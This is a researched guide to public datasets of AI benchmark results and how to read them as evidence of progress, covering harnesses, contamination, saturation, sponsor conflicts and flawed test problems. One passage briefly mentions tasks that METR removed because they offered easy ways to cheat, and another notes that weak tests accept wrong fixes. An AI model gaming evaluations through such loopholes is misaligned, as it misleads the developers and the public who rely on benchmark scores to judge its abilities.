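# Public datasets of AI accomplishments: how to read them as evidence of the pace of progress

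## What the datasets record and how they came about

Public datasets of AI accomplishments record what artificial intelligence systems have done. Each entry lists a system, the task or test it faced, the result, the date and the source. Universities, non-profit institutes, companies and volunteers have been compiling these datasets for more than a decade. Governments, journalists and researchers use them to gauge how capable AI has become and how quickly it is improving. An entry can show that a system did a particular thing under particular conditions, but it can't by itself show how well the same system would do on work that nobody has turned into a test.

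### Three kinds of entry

Most entries are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, of the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove a conjecture without human help on a budget of $300. It has to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. The resulting entry reads "GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős, 3%, 2026", with Epoch AI as the source. Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, is a research institute that tracks AI progress.

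Other entries measure a task by the time it takes a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, that length is 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the time a person needs for such a task, and the model may have worked for a few minutes.

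Accomplishments are one-off results outside any benchmark. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have made a significant contribution to this problem on their own. Epoch calls such results an existence proof. They show that AI can do something, but not how often it would succeed on comparable problems.

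Some cases fall between benchmark results and accomplishments. Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture in 2019 that they could not solve then or in several attempts since. Brian submitted it to Epoch AI's list of open research problems, and Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI has now solved it. Epoch calls the list a benchmark, but most readers will care about the single result, as they would with any accomplishment.

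A record of solved problems can give a very different impression from a benchmark score, as Erdős problems show. They were among the first open problems that AI solved, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that they became an informal yardstick for mathematical ability. The score on the benchmark is 3%, whereas anyone who followed only the news of solved problems would have guessed at a high success rate. The benchmark score is also skewed, because Bloom chose from problems still open in August 2026, which excluded every one that AI had already solved.

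### What stands behind a score

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and limits the time or the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). When Epoch AI launched its list of open problems in July 2026, it gave each model a Python tool, a command line and web search, allowed a million tokens of output per attempt, and ran every problem four times.

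A model's result may change with the harness used to test it. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 48 very hard maths problems twice, once by typing a simple prompt into the web app and grading the answers by hand, and once through Epoch's usual software. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, and eight (17%) across the two runs. With only one run in each set-up, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the harness and how much from chance.

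The frontier score on a benchmark is the best result that any system had reached by a given date. Charts of AI progress usually show frontier scores, often with a line for the human baseline, which is the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks. The position of that line depends on which people the testers chose for comparison. For example, there are at least two defensible dates for when AI matched humans on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), on a version of the test that allows five guesses per image, programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another three to reach that of a trained one.

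Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Readers may then mistake memorization for skill. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for contamination and other defects, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and unstable test set-ups. They found documented problems of this kind in 40 of the 60.

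The same researchers studied saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. They distinguish this from stagnation, where the leaders have similar scores well below the ceiling and a better model could still score clearly higher. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the difference one would expect from having only a limited number of questions, to get a ratio R. Their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. By their calculation, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

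The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it sounds, partly because it depends on how the standard error is computed. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, the index is 0.86 with the square root, well into the saturated range, but about 0.05 with the full 400. In their own sensitivity test, switching to the full number barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, not how high they are, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated. Still, it seems safe to conclude that many benchmarks in current use do not clearly separate the top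 models.

### From volunteer notebooks to in-house testing

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), an online notebook of AI results. It merged collections that individual enthusiasts and researchers had kept separately, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables for machine vision, Gabriel Synnaeve's for speech recognition, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs, and Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The notebook had three layers. A problem was an important category of task, such as image classification. A metric was one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually tied to a set of test data. A measurement was a particular system's score at a particular time. Some problems also had a label for the level of human ability they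 required, from what most people can do to what no person or organisation can yet do. Eckersley and Nasser called this standard very arbitrary but familiar.

They asked contributors to concentrate on results that were at or near the frontier when published. This was sensible for a small team, but it means the notebook tracks the best systems and has little about ordinary ones. Some dates may also be wrong, because researchers often revise a paper and improve its results, and for about the first hundred measurements the team had not carefully checked which version first reported the score. Such errors can distort a curve of progress, though they do no harm to a list of achievements.

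Eckersley and Nasser wanted the notebook to inform the public. In the project's code repository, they explain that journalists, policy makers and users of technology need to understand the state of the field before its risks arrive. They said datasets were missing because there were "a tiny number of us", and invited anyone who asked about one to add it. They hoped the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort, but nobody has updated it since 2017.

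Stanford University's AI Index began in November of the same year and used data from the EFF, among other sources. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, told Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) that "in many ways, we are flying blind" in discussions of AI. The first edition followed at least 18 measures, many of which did not measure what AI could do, such as the numbers of papers published, students enrolled, start-ups founded and mentions in the press. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates these "how much" measures from the "how good" ones, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. The distinction still matters when someone cites the Index, because a finding like the first edition's 14-fold rise in active AI start-ups since 2000 is evidence of interest and money rather than of technical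 progress. The Index had paid staff, corporate funding and a university behind it, and Stanford has continued to publish new editions.

Three years later, researchers working with the European Commission thought the gap remained. In *Tracking AI*, a 2020 conference paper, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez wrote that policy makers had no way of assessing what AI systems could do. They listed eight existing projects, including the EFF notebook and the AI Index, and complained that such efforts covered only parts of AI, lacked stable institutions, or aimed more at helping researchers improve their systems than at understanding them. They noted that many soon closed for lack of momentum, funding or popularity. They proposed a database, the AI Collaboratory, that would record the system (who), the task (what) and the testing apparatus (how) for every result. The testing apparatus corresponds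 roughly to the harness, a detail that older collections often left out.

By far the largest project on their list was Papers with Code, a community site that opened in 2018. It linked research papers to their code and reported results, and both authors and outsiders could submit scores. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues extracted 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from it for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates, and the rest had too few to show much of a trend. The results were also reported in many different metrics. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, from the same Vienna group, built a hand-curated map of AI tasks and results for *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (2022),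 and it contained 1,995 properties for performance metrics.

Papers with Code joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, with assurances that it would stay neutral, open and free. The company, by then called Meta, closed it in July 2025. *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, published by CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a replacement, puts the date at 24–25 July, based on what users cite. Coursera states that the data remain publicly available, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) lists historical benchmark tables and links to independent code among the things that nobody can fully recover, partly because outsiders contributed so many of the entries. Both can be true, since an archived copy preserves the old scores but not the live site where people corrected and added to them. Niels, a member of the open-source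 team at the AI company Hugging Face, has since been working on a revival in which AI agents read the papers and he checks what they extract.

Early collections went out of date partly because they depended on unpaid contributors or on a host whose priorities could change. Scores on many benchmarks had also levelled off. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of best results by shape, and 378 fell into a group that neared its highest values early and then barely rose. They point out that a curve can go flat because the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the test, or no higher score is possible. In a collection maintained by volunteers, a curve can also go flat because people stopped entering results. A flat line in an old dataset is therefore poor evidence that AI progress slowed.

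Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024. Its staff ran standardised tests on the models themselves, instead of following the usual practice of relying on AI companies' claims about their own products, and provided downloadable data and details of each model. A single tester can give every model the same questions under the same conditions and publish the poor scores along with the good ones, which is hard for collections compiled from papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes an automated collection of that type. It notes that the collection may merge results from different test procedures into one ranking, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.

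The Hub's consistency limited its breadth. It opened with two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, which has the hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competitions. Epoch runs the tests in-house, but some ties to the companies remain. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks that Epoch planned to add next. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI has access to the questions and solutions for 28 of them, and Epoch holds back the other 20.

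## Choosing a collection and knowing how results get into it

Six live collections cover most of what a reader will need in late 2026. They differ in subject and size, but the more useful differences are who ran the tests and how much of the record outsiders can inspect.

Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub combines Epoch's own test results with scores from other sources. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code behind its estimates of how long a task each model can manage. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes Stanford's AI Index as a yearly compilation of data on AI and Artificial Analysis as an independent benchmarking company. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, publishes verified scores on ARC-AGI, its series of abstract puzzles. Our World in Data, a website that republishes other people's research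 data, has a chart called *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*.

| Collection | What it covers | Who runs the tests | What readers can get | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | Maths, coding, science, computer use and more; its combined index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models | Epoch, benchmark creators or AI developers | Scores, sources and settings, with full logs for many of Epoch's own runs | Often on the day a model comes out |
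| METR's time horizons | Tasks timed against people, mostly in software | METR | Raw data and analysis code | Periodic, with some models skipped |
| Stanford AI Index | AI performance, research, investment and education | Mostly other organisations | A long report | Yearly |
| Artificial Analysis | Language models and other commercial AI systems | Artificial Analysis | Scores and a combined index | As models come out |
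| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI puzzles | ARC Prize, for verified results | Scores | As models come out |
| Our World in Data's chart | 12 benchmarks, 1998–2023 | Other researchers | Chart and data | Last in April 2024, next due in January 2027 |

Epoch and Our World in Data both use a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source. In Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024), however, results from outside projects keep their original licences, and the test questions belong to whoever wrote them. The CSV file is the simplest download, but unlike Epoch's Python library, it loses some links between records, such as the one between a score and the details of the model tested.

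The Our World in Data chart in the last row of the table is on a live site, but its scores stop in 2023, before most of the models that people now argue about. The chart sets human performance at 0 and the first AI system's score at −100. If the first system got 40% and people get 90%, a later score of 65% appears as −50, halfway between the two. The chart's labels are broader than the tests behind them. "Reading comprehension" is one set of questions called SQuAD 1.1, and "predictive reasoning" is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scenario. So a line that crosses zero shows only that AI systems outscored people on that test.

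METR's figures come in editions, and readers shouldn't mix them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models' time horizons with different testing software and a larger set of tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR later found a modelling mistake. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A chart copied before the fix therefore shows faster growth than the corrected data.

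The collections also borrow from one another. Epoch's combined index includes METR's time-horizon results and two versions of ARC-AGI, and the AI Index has commissioned data analysis from Epoch (Epoch AI, 2026). If two collections agree, a reader should check whether they share a source before treating the agreement as confirmation.

### How a result enters Epoch's hub

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from results on many benchmarks. Those results come from the hub, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* groups the benchmarks by source. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on AI developers' own reports for 14. Four of the 13 are FrontierMath entries, because Epoch lists the old and corrected versions of two difficulty levels separately.

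Counts like these go out of date quickly. The list includes EBR-bench, a board-game test that Epoch launched around the start of July 2026, so the totals can't be older than that. Epoch AI's overview of the index gives only 41 benchmarks, but 59 is the better number to cite because Epoch generates the longer list from the settings used to calculate the index. The hub contains more benchmarks than the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports nine new benchmarks in June and another 13 by 8 July, and only seven of those 13 feed the ECI.

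Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions that was on the hub when it opened. Once a company makes a model available, Epoch gives it the questions through Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch leaves the system prompt empty, keeps the default setting for how much answers vary, and asks the model to reason before it answers. According to Epoch AI's notes on the hub, it repeats the test 16 times for most models and shows the average with a margin of one standard error either side. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) adds that Epoch stores the prompt, response and score for each question. Anyone can read these logs after solving a CAPTCHA, which is meant to stop bots from copying the questions into training data.

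The main benefit of this route is consistency. In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three times that error, so luck in Epoch's runs is unlikely to explain it. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings but can't say which, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Anyone who compared Anthropic's 65% with Epoch's figure for a rival model would be comparing test settings as well as models.

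Consistent test conditions can still understate a particular model's ability. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it put answers in the wrong format and Epoch's software gave no points for those. This is clear from the log, but a reader who sees only the chart might conclude that the model knew very little science.

The logs aren't complete either. Epoch withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, a set of school competition problems, because of a copyright question. For FrontierMath, it shows the model's work only on the public problems, which number 12 out of 338 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It withholds the rest to keep the problems out of training data. Epoch does publish the full FrontierMath prompt and the token limits. A model can use at most a million tokens, and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer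 in its next message. Outsiders can therefore check how Epoch ran the test, but not how a model reached most of its answers.

Epoch AI uses outside leaderboards for tests that would be too expensive for it to run, and favours tests that are rigorous, widely used and close to economically valuable work. It takes scores from the benchmark creators' official leaderboard where possible, and records a source and a link beside each one so that readers can trace it. Epoch AI says it knows less about how these tests were run than about its own, and it relies on the creators to verify submissions. Before comparing two models on such a leaderboard, a reader has to find out whether they used the same harness.

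The scores from developers' reports are mostly on old tests, such as GSM8K's school arithmetic and MMLU's exam questions. Epoch AI copies them from model cards and technical reports, the documents in which companies describe their own models. It added them because a wider spread of difficulty makes the index more precise. Epoch acknowledges that companies may choose scores that make them look good, but argues that results from the other two routes dilute this bias because they are published whatever the outcome. This argument is fair for a recent model with a dozen independent scores, but weaker for a model from 2023 if most of its few scores came from its developer.

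Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing and known errors. It leaves out models released before 2023, for which it has too few scores. For each benchmark, it uses the model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort, so someone using a cheaper setting may get noticeably worse work from the same model.

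### What the collections cover well and badly

Mathematics, coding and questions with known answers dominate Epoch's list. At least seven of the 59 entries are maths tests and at least six are about writing software, while others cover science and general knowledge. No entry tests a robot. The closest are tests like PIQA, which asks written questions about everyday physical tasks. The Agent Company covers work with other people, using a simulated office in which language models play the colleagues. A few entries test long projects, mostly in software.

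Much of this pattern comes from how much work marking takes. A FrontierMath answer is a short piece of Python code that returns a number or a formula, and a program can mark it right or wrong in seconds. Epoch AI accepts a problem for its list of open research problems only if a computer can verify the solution, so that nobody has to read an AI-written proof after every test. The rule is sensible, but it excludes problems where the useful answer would be a new concept or an explanation.

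A week spent negotiating with a supplier or a year spent running a building site has no answer key, so an expert has to judge the result, and two experts may disagree. Nobody can repeat the year 16 times to get an average. Even when people compare AI systems' work directly, their verdicts may not fit a collection's format. The ECI requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out WebDev Arena, which uses people's votes on the web pages that models build to rank the models on an open-ended scale.

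Another reason long tasks are expensive is that someone has to establish how long they take a person. They also need careful checking. METR explained that, when it revised its suite, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The revised suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so results on them depend heavily on which tasks were included.

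MirrorCode, which Epoch built with METR, avoids part of the problem. Models work alone for up to weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and testers can compare each copy with the original. By early July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI. Most long projects in ordinary life have no finished original, so generalising to them from this kind of project would be risky.

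A collection can have gaps even in subjects that are easy to score automatically. Computers can easily mark many cybersecurity tasks, for example, because a system either gets into the target or doesn't. Yet the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch had to bring in 34 more to build a separate cyber score. If one collection has nothing on a subject, it's worth checking another before concluding that nobody has measured it.

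Epoch AI has shown some interest in physical work. It received $100,000 for robotics research in December 2025 and listed trends in robotics among the topics it hoped to study in 2026. For now, a rising index is substantial evidence of progress in maths, code and answerable questions, but very little evidence that a machine could install a kitchen.

### Who paid, and who could see the questions

FrontierMath raises two concerns about sponsorship. A sponsor who pays for a test may influence what gets tested, and one who can see the answers could, in principle, train a model on them, which threatens the score more directly.

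OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's problems. It can see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch describes these terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which it published after the benchmark was in use. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and didn't have it when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.

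OpenAI's o3 model had just set a record on the test, which made matters worse. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but he told readers that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on held-back problems (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest. Another proposed that OpenAI put in writing its promise about how it used the data, since breaking a vague verbal agreement carries less legal risk than breaking a written one.

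This means that outsiders have to take more on trust for OpenAI's models than for anyone else's, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. In June 2025, Sevilla acknowledged in Epoch AI's account of its work that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

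The main safeguard is the held-back problems, which a reader can use to check a company's results. If the company had trained on the answers it could see, its model should do better on the visible problems than on the hidden ones. But there are too few problems to detect a small difference. The original Tier 4, the hardest level, had 28 visible and 20 hidden problems. For a model whose true success rate is 50% on both sets, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 percentage points. A ten-point advantage on the visible problems would therefore prove nothing, and equal scores would rule out only a large advantage.

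Google DeepMind's link to the ECI worries me less because it doesn't give anyone the answers to a test.

Google paid for the paper that set out the index's method, and members of its AGI safety and alignment team helped write it. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product and says it holds full rights to it. The code is public, so if the formula favoured Google's models, a critic could show this by rerunning it with different assumptions.

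Epoch's other income matters too. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, totaling about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It also lists work in 2026 with OpenAI on an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for the open problems, and with Google DeepMind on an evaluation of its AI co-mathematician. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. This is unusually full disclosure, but it doesn't include amounts for the commercial work, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income depends on the companies it tests.

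Other evaluators are in the same position as Epoch. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the companies they assess. They point to minimum conditions that outside evaluators have proposed, which cover access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. They also simulated a market with six AI companies to test the effect of keeping benchmark contents private. This narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The customers were simulated, so this is weak evidence about real ones, but it is a reason not to assume that secrecy fully solves the problem.

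### Matching the collection to the question

For someone who wants to know whether AI has become better at coding, Epoch's hub is the best place to start, because it has several software benchmarks and keeps its own runs separate from outside results. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix reported faults in real software, provides a longer history, and MirrorCode leaves more room for scores to rise. It is best to plot each benchmark separately and read a few logs where Epoch provides them. Epoch's software score can show that a model is better at code than its general level would suggest, but not whether coding has improved faster than other skills, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

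The ECI is more suitable for comparing all-round ability than any single benchmark because it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and old scores can shift when Epoch adds new data, so it helps to record the download date. Artificial Analysis is useful as a cross-check. Anyone who counts security work or manual skill as part of all-round ability will need other evidence as well.

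METR's data suit questions about long tasks because they relate each model's success to the time a person would need. They work best for models up to about the start of 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning it has too few tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. MirrorCode is a better test of those models on long software projects, but its scores are percentages that can't be converted into hours of human work.

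## Checking whether a single result can be trusted

Even a carefully compiled dataset can contain misleading results. Six checks catch most problems, and the first few usually take a minute each.

| Check | Sign of trouble in the data |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The developer's figure is well above an independent one |
| On which version? | Two scores rest on different numbers of problems, or every model's score jumps on the date of a revision |
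| With which harness? | One model has two very different scores on the same test |
| With how much computing per task? | Answers break off at a limit, or scores keep rising with the budget |
| Over how many runs? | Models swap places when someone repeats the test |
| Were the problems public? | A model does better on published problems than on hidden ones, or can recite a solution |

### Who ran it, and on which version

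A developer's own score is worth checking, but it shouldn't be dismissed automatically. Epoch AI ran eight leading models on GPQA Diamond's science questions and compared the results with the scores their developers had published or endorsed. The published score was higher for six of the eight, but no gap exceeded three points and none was statistically significant. The comparison would have missed a small exaggeration, because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. A developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly four to six points for the gap to be statistically significant.

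Results from companies that sell products built around a model need more care. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a set of puzzle games where the model's official score is 30.16%. Strands ran the test itself with its own software. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, recognises only scores it has verified on its hidden tasks, so the two figures don't belong on the same chart.

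It also helps to know who chose the questions, and how. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those five will score lower on the test than an equally able model that wasn't used to select the questions.

A test can change while its name stays the same, which causes confusion. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, officially has 500 problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of them for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. This difference is minor. Leaving out 16 problems could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and would have changed GPT-5 Mini's by 0.1.

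The choice of subset can matter much more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, about 70% higher than its official score of 7.8%.

Sometimes a score is enough to show which version of a benchmark was used. Epoch's figures for FrontierMath Tier 4 normally cover its 41 private problems, so a single run can produce 48.8% (20 correct) or 51.2% (21 correct) but nothing in between. A single-run score of exactly 50% must have come from a different set of problems.

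### When the problems themselves are wrong

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

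In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the description didn't specify. One task was to have a program read type hints in Python code, and the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description at all. In one of these, the original fix repaired three separate faults but the description covered only one, so a model could fix that fault and still fail. The other seven had assorted problems.

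These flaws all lower scores, because correct work gets no credit. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set, so a capable model that had never seen the answers might score no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A reader who didn't know about the flaws could easily have mistaken the levelling-off for a limit of the technology.

The 59% figure applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. Those were problems o3 had failed, so they would include a disproportionate share of the impossible ones. The other 362 problems are less likely to have over-strict tests, since o3 solved them consistently. But their tests may be so weak that a wrong fix passes, and an audit of failures will mostly miss this flaw because the model appears to have succeeded. OpenAI's audit therefore shows that at least 16.4% of the whole set is broken, but it gives no useful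 maximum. Finding the actual rate would require reviewing a random sample of all 500 problems, including those o3 solved.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes, so passing the tests evidently doesn't show that a fix is good enough to use. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often the tests are wrong, though, because a maintainer may reject a working fix for being badly written.

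OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, working separately with five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the earlier audit, this one started from the whole public set and also looked for weak tests. It may still have missed flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, since they had no deeper review.

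A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. Some of these will be incomplete fixes that a weak test accepted. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution. Because broken tasks can raise or lower a score, readers can't correct a SWE-bench Pro result by adding or subtracting 30%.

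FrontierMath is the clearest case because Epoch reviewed the full benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after people had reviewed the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 on 12 June. Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this figure covers the whole set.

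A wrong answer key lowers the score of any model that gets the right answer. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was ahead, but a poor guide to how much mathematics the models could do. A chart that joins old and new scores in one line will show a jump in June 2026 that came from the corrections.

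Checking every question by hand is slow. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* describes a statistical method that narrows the search by using the pattern of models' answers to flag questions that may be faulty. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty.

### Which harness: two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same games.

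The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can keep using its earlier work.

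OpenAI had already tried both features on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

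ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, with these scores and costs (to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
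| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures come from different rows. At the same effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra got 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning set to "none". Among the Standard scores, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. It's hard to see why the model would really be better without reasoning, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between those scores.

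Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models, because it comes from the Standard harness, the interface that every company's model uses. On that harness, Opus 5 scored 30.16% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that it had published the same comparison without the caveat that the harnesses differed. Astra's lead is large either way, but its score is almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison and eight times Sol's when both use the Standard harness.

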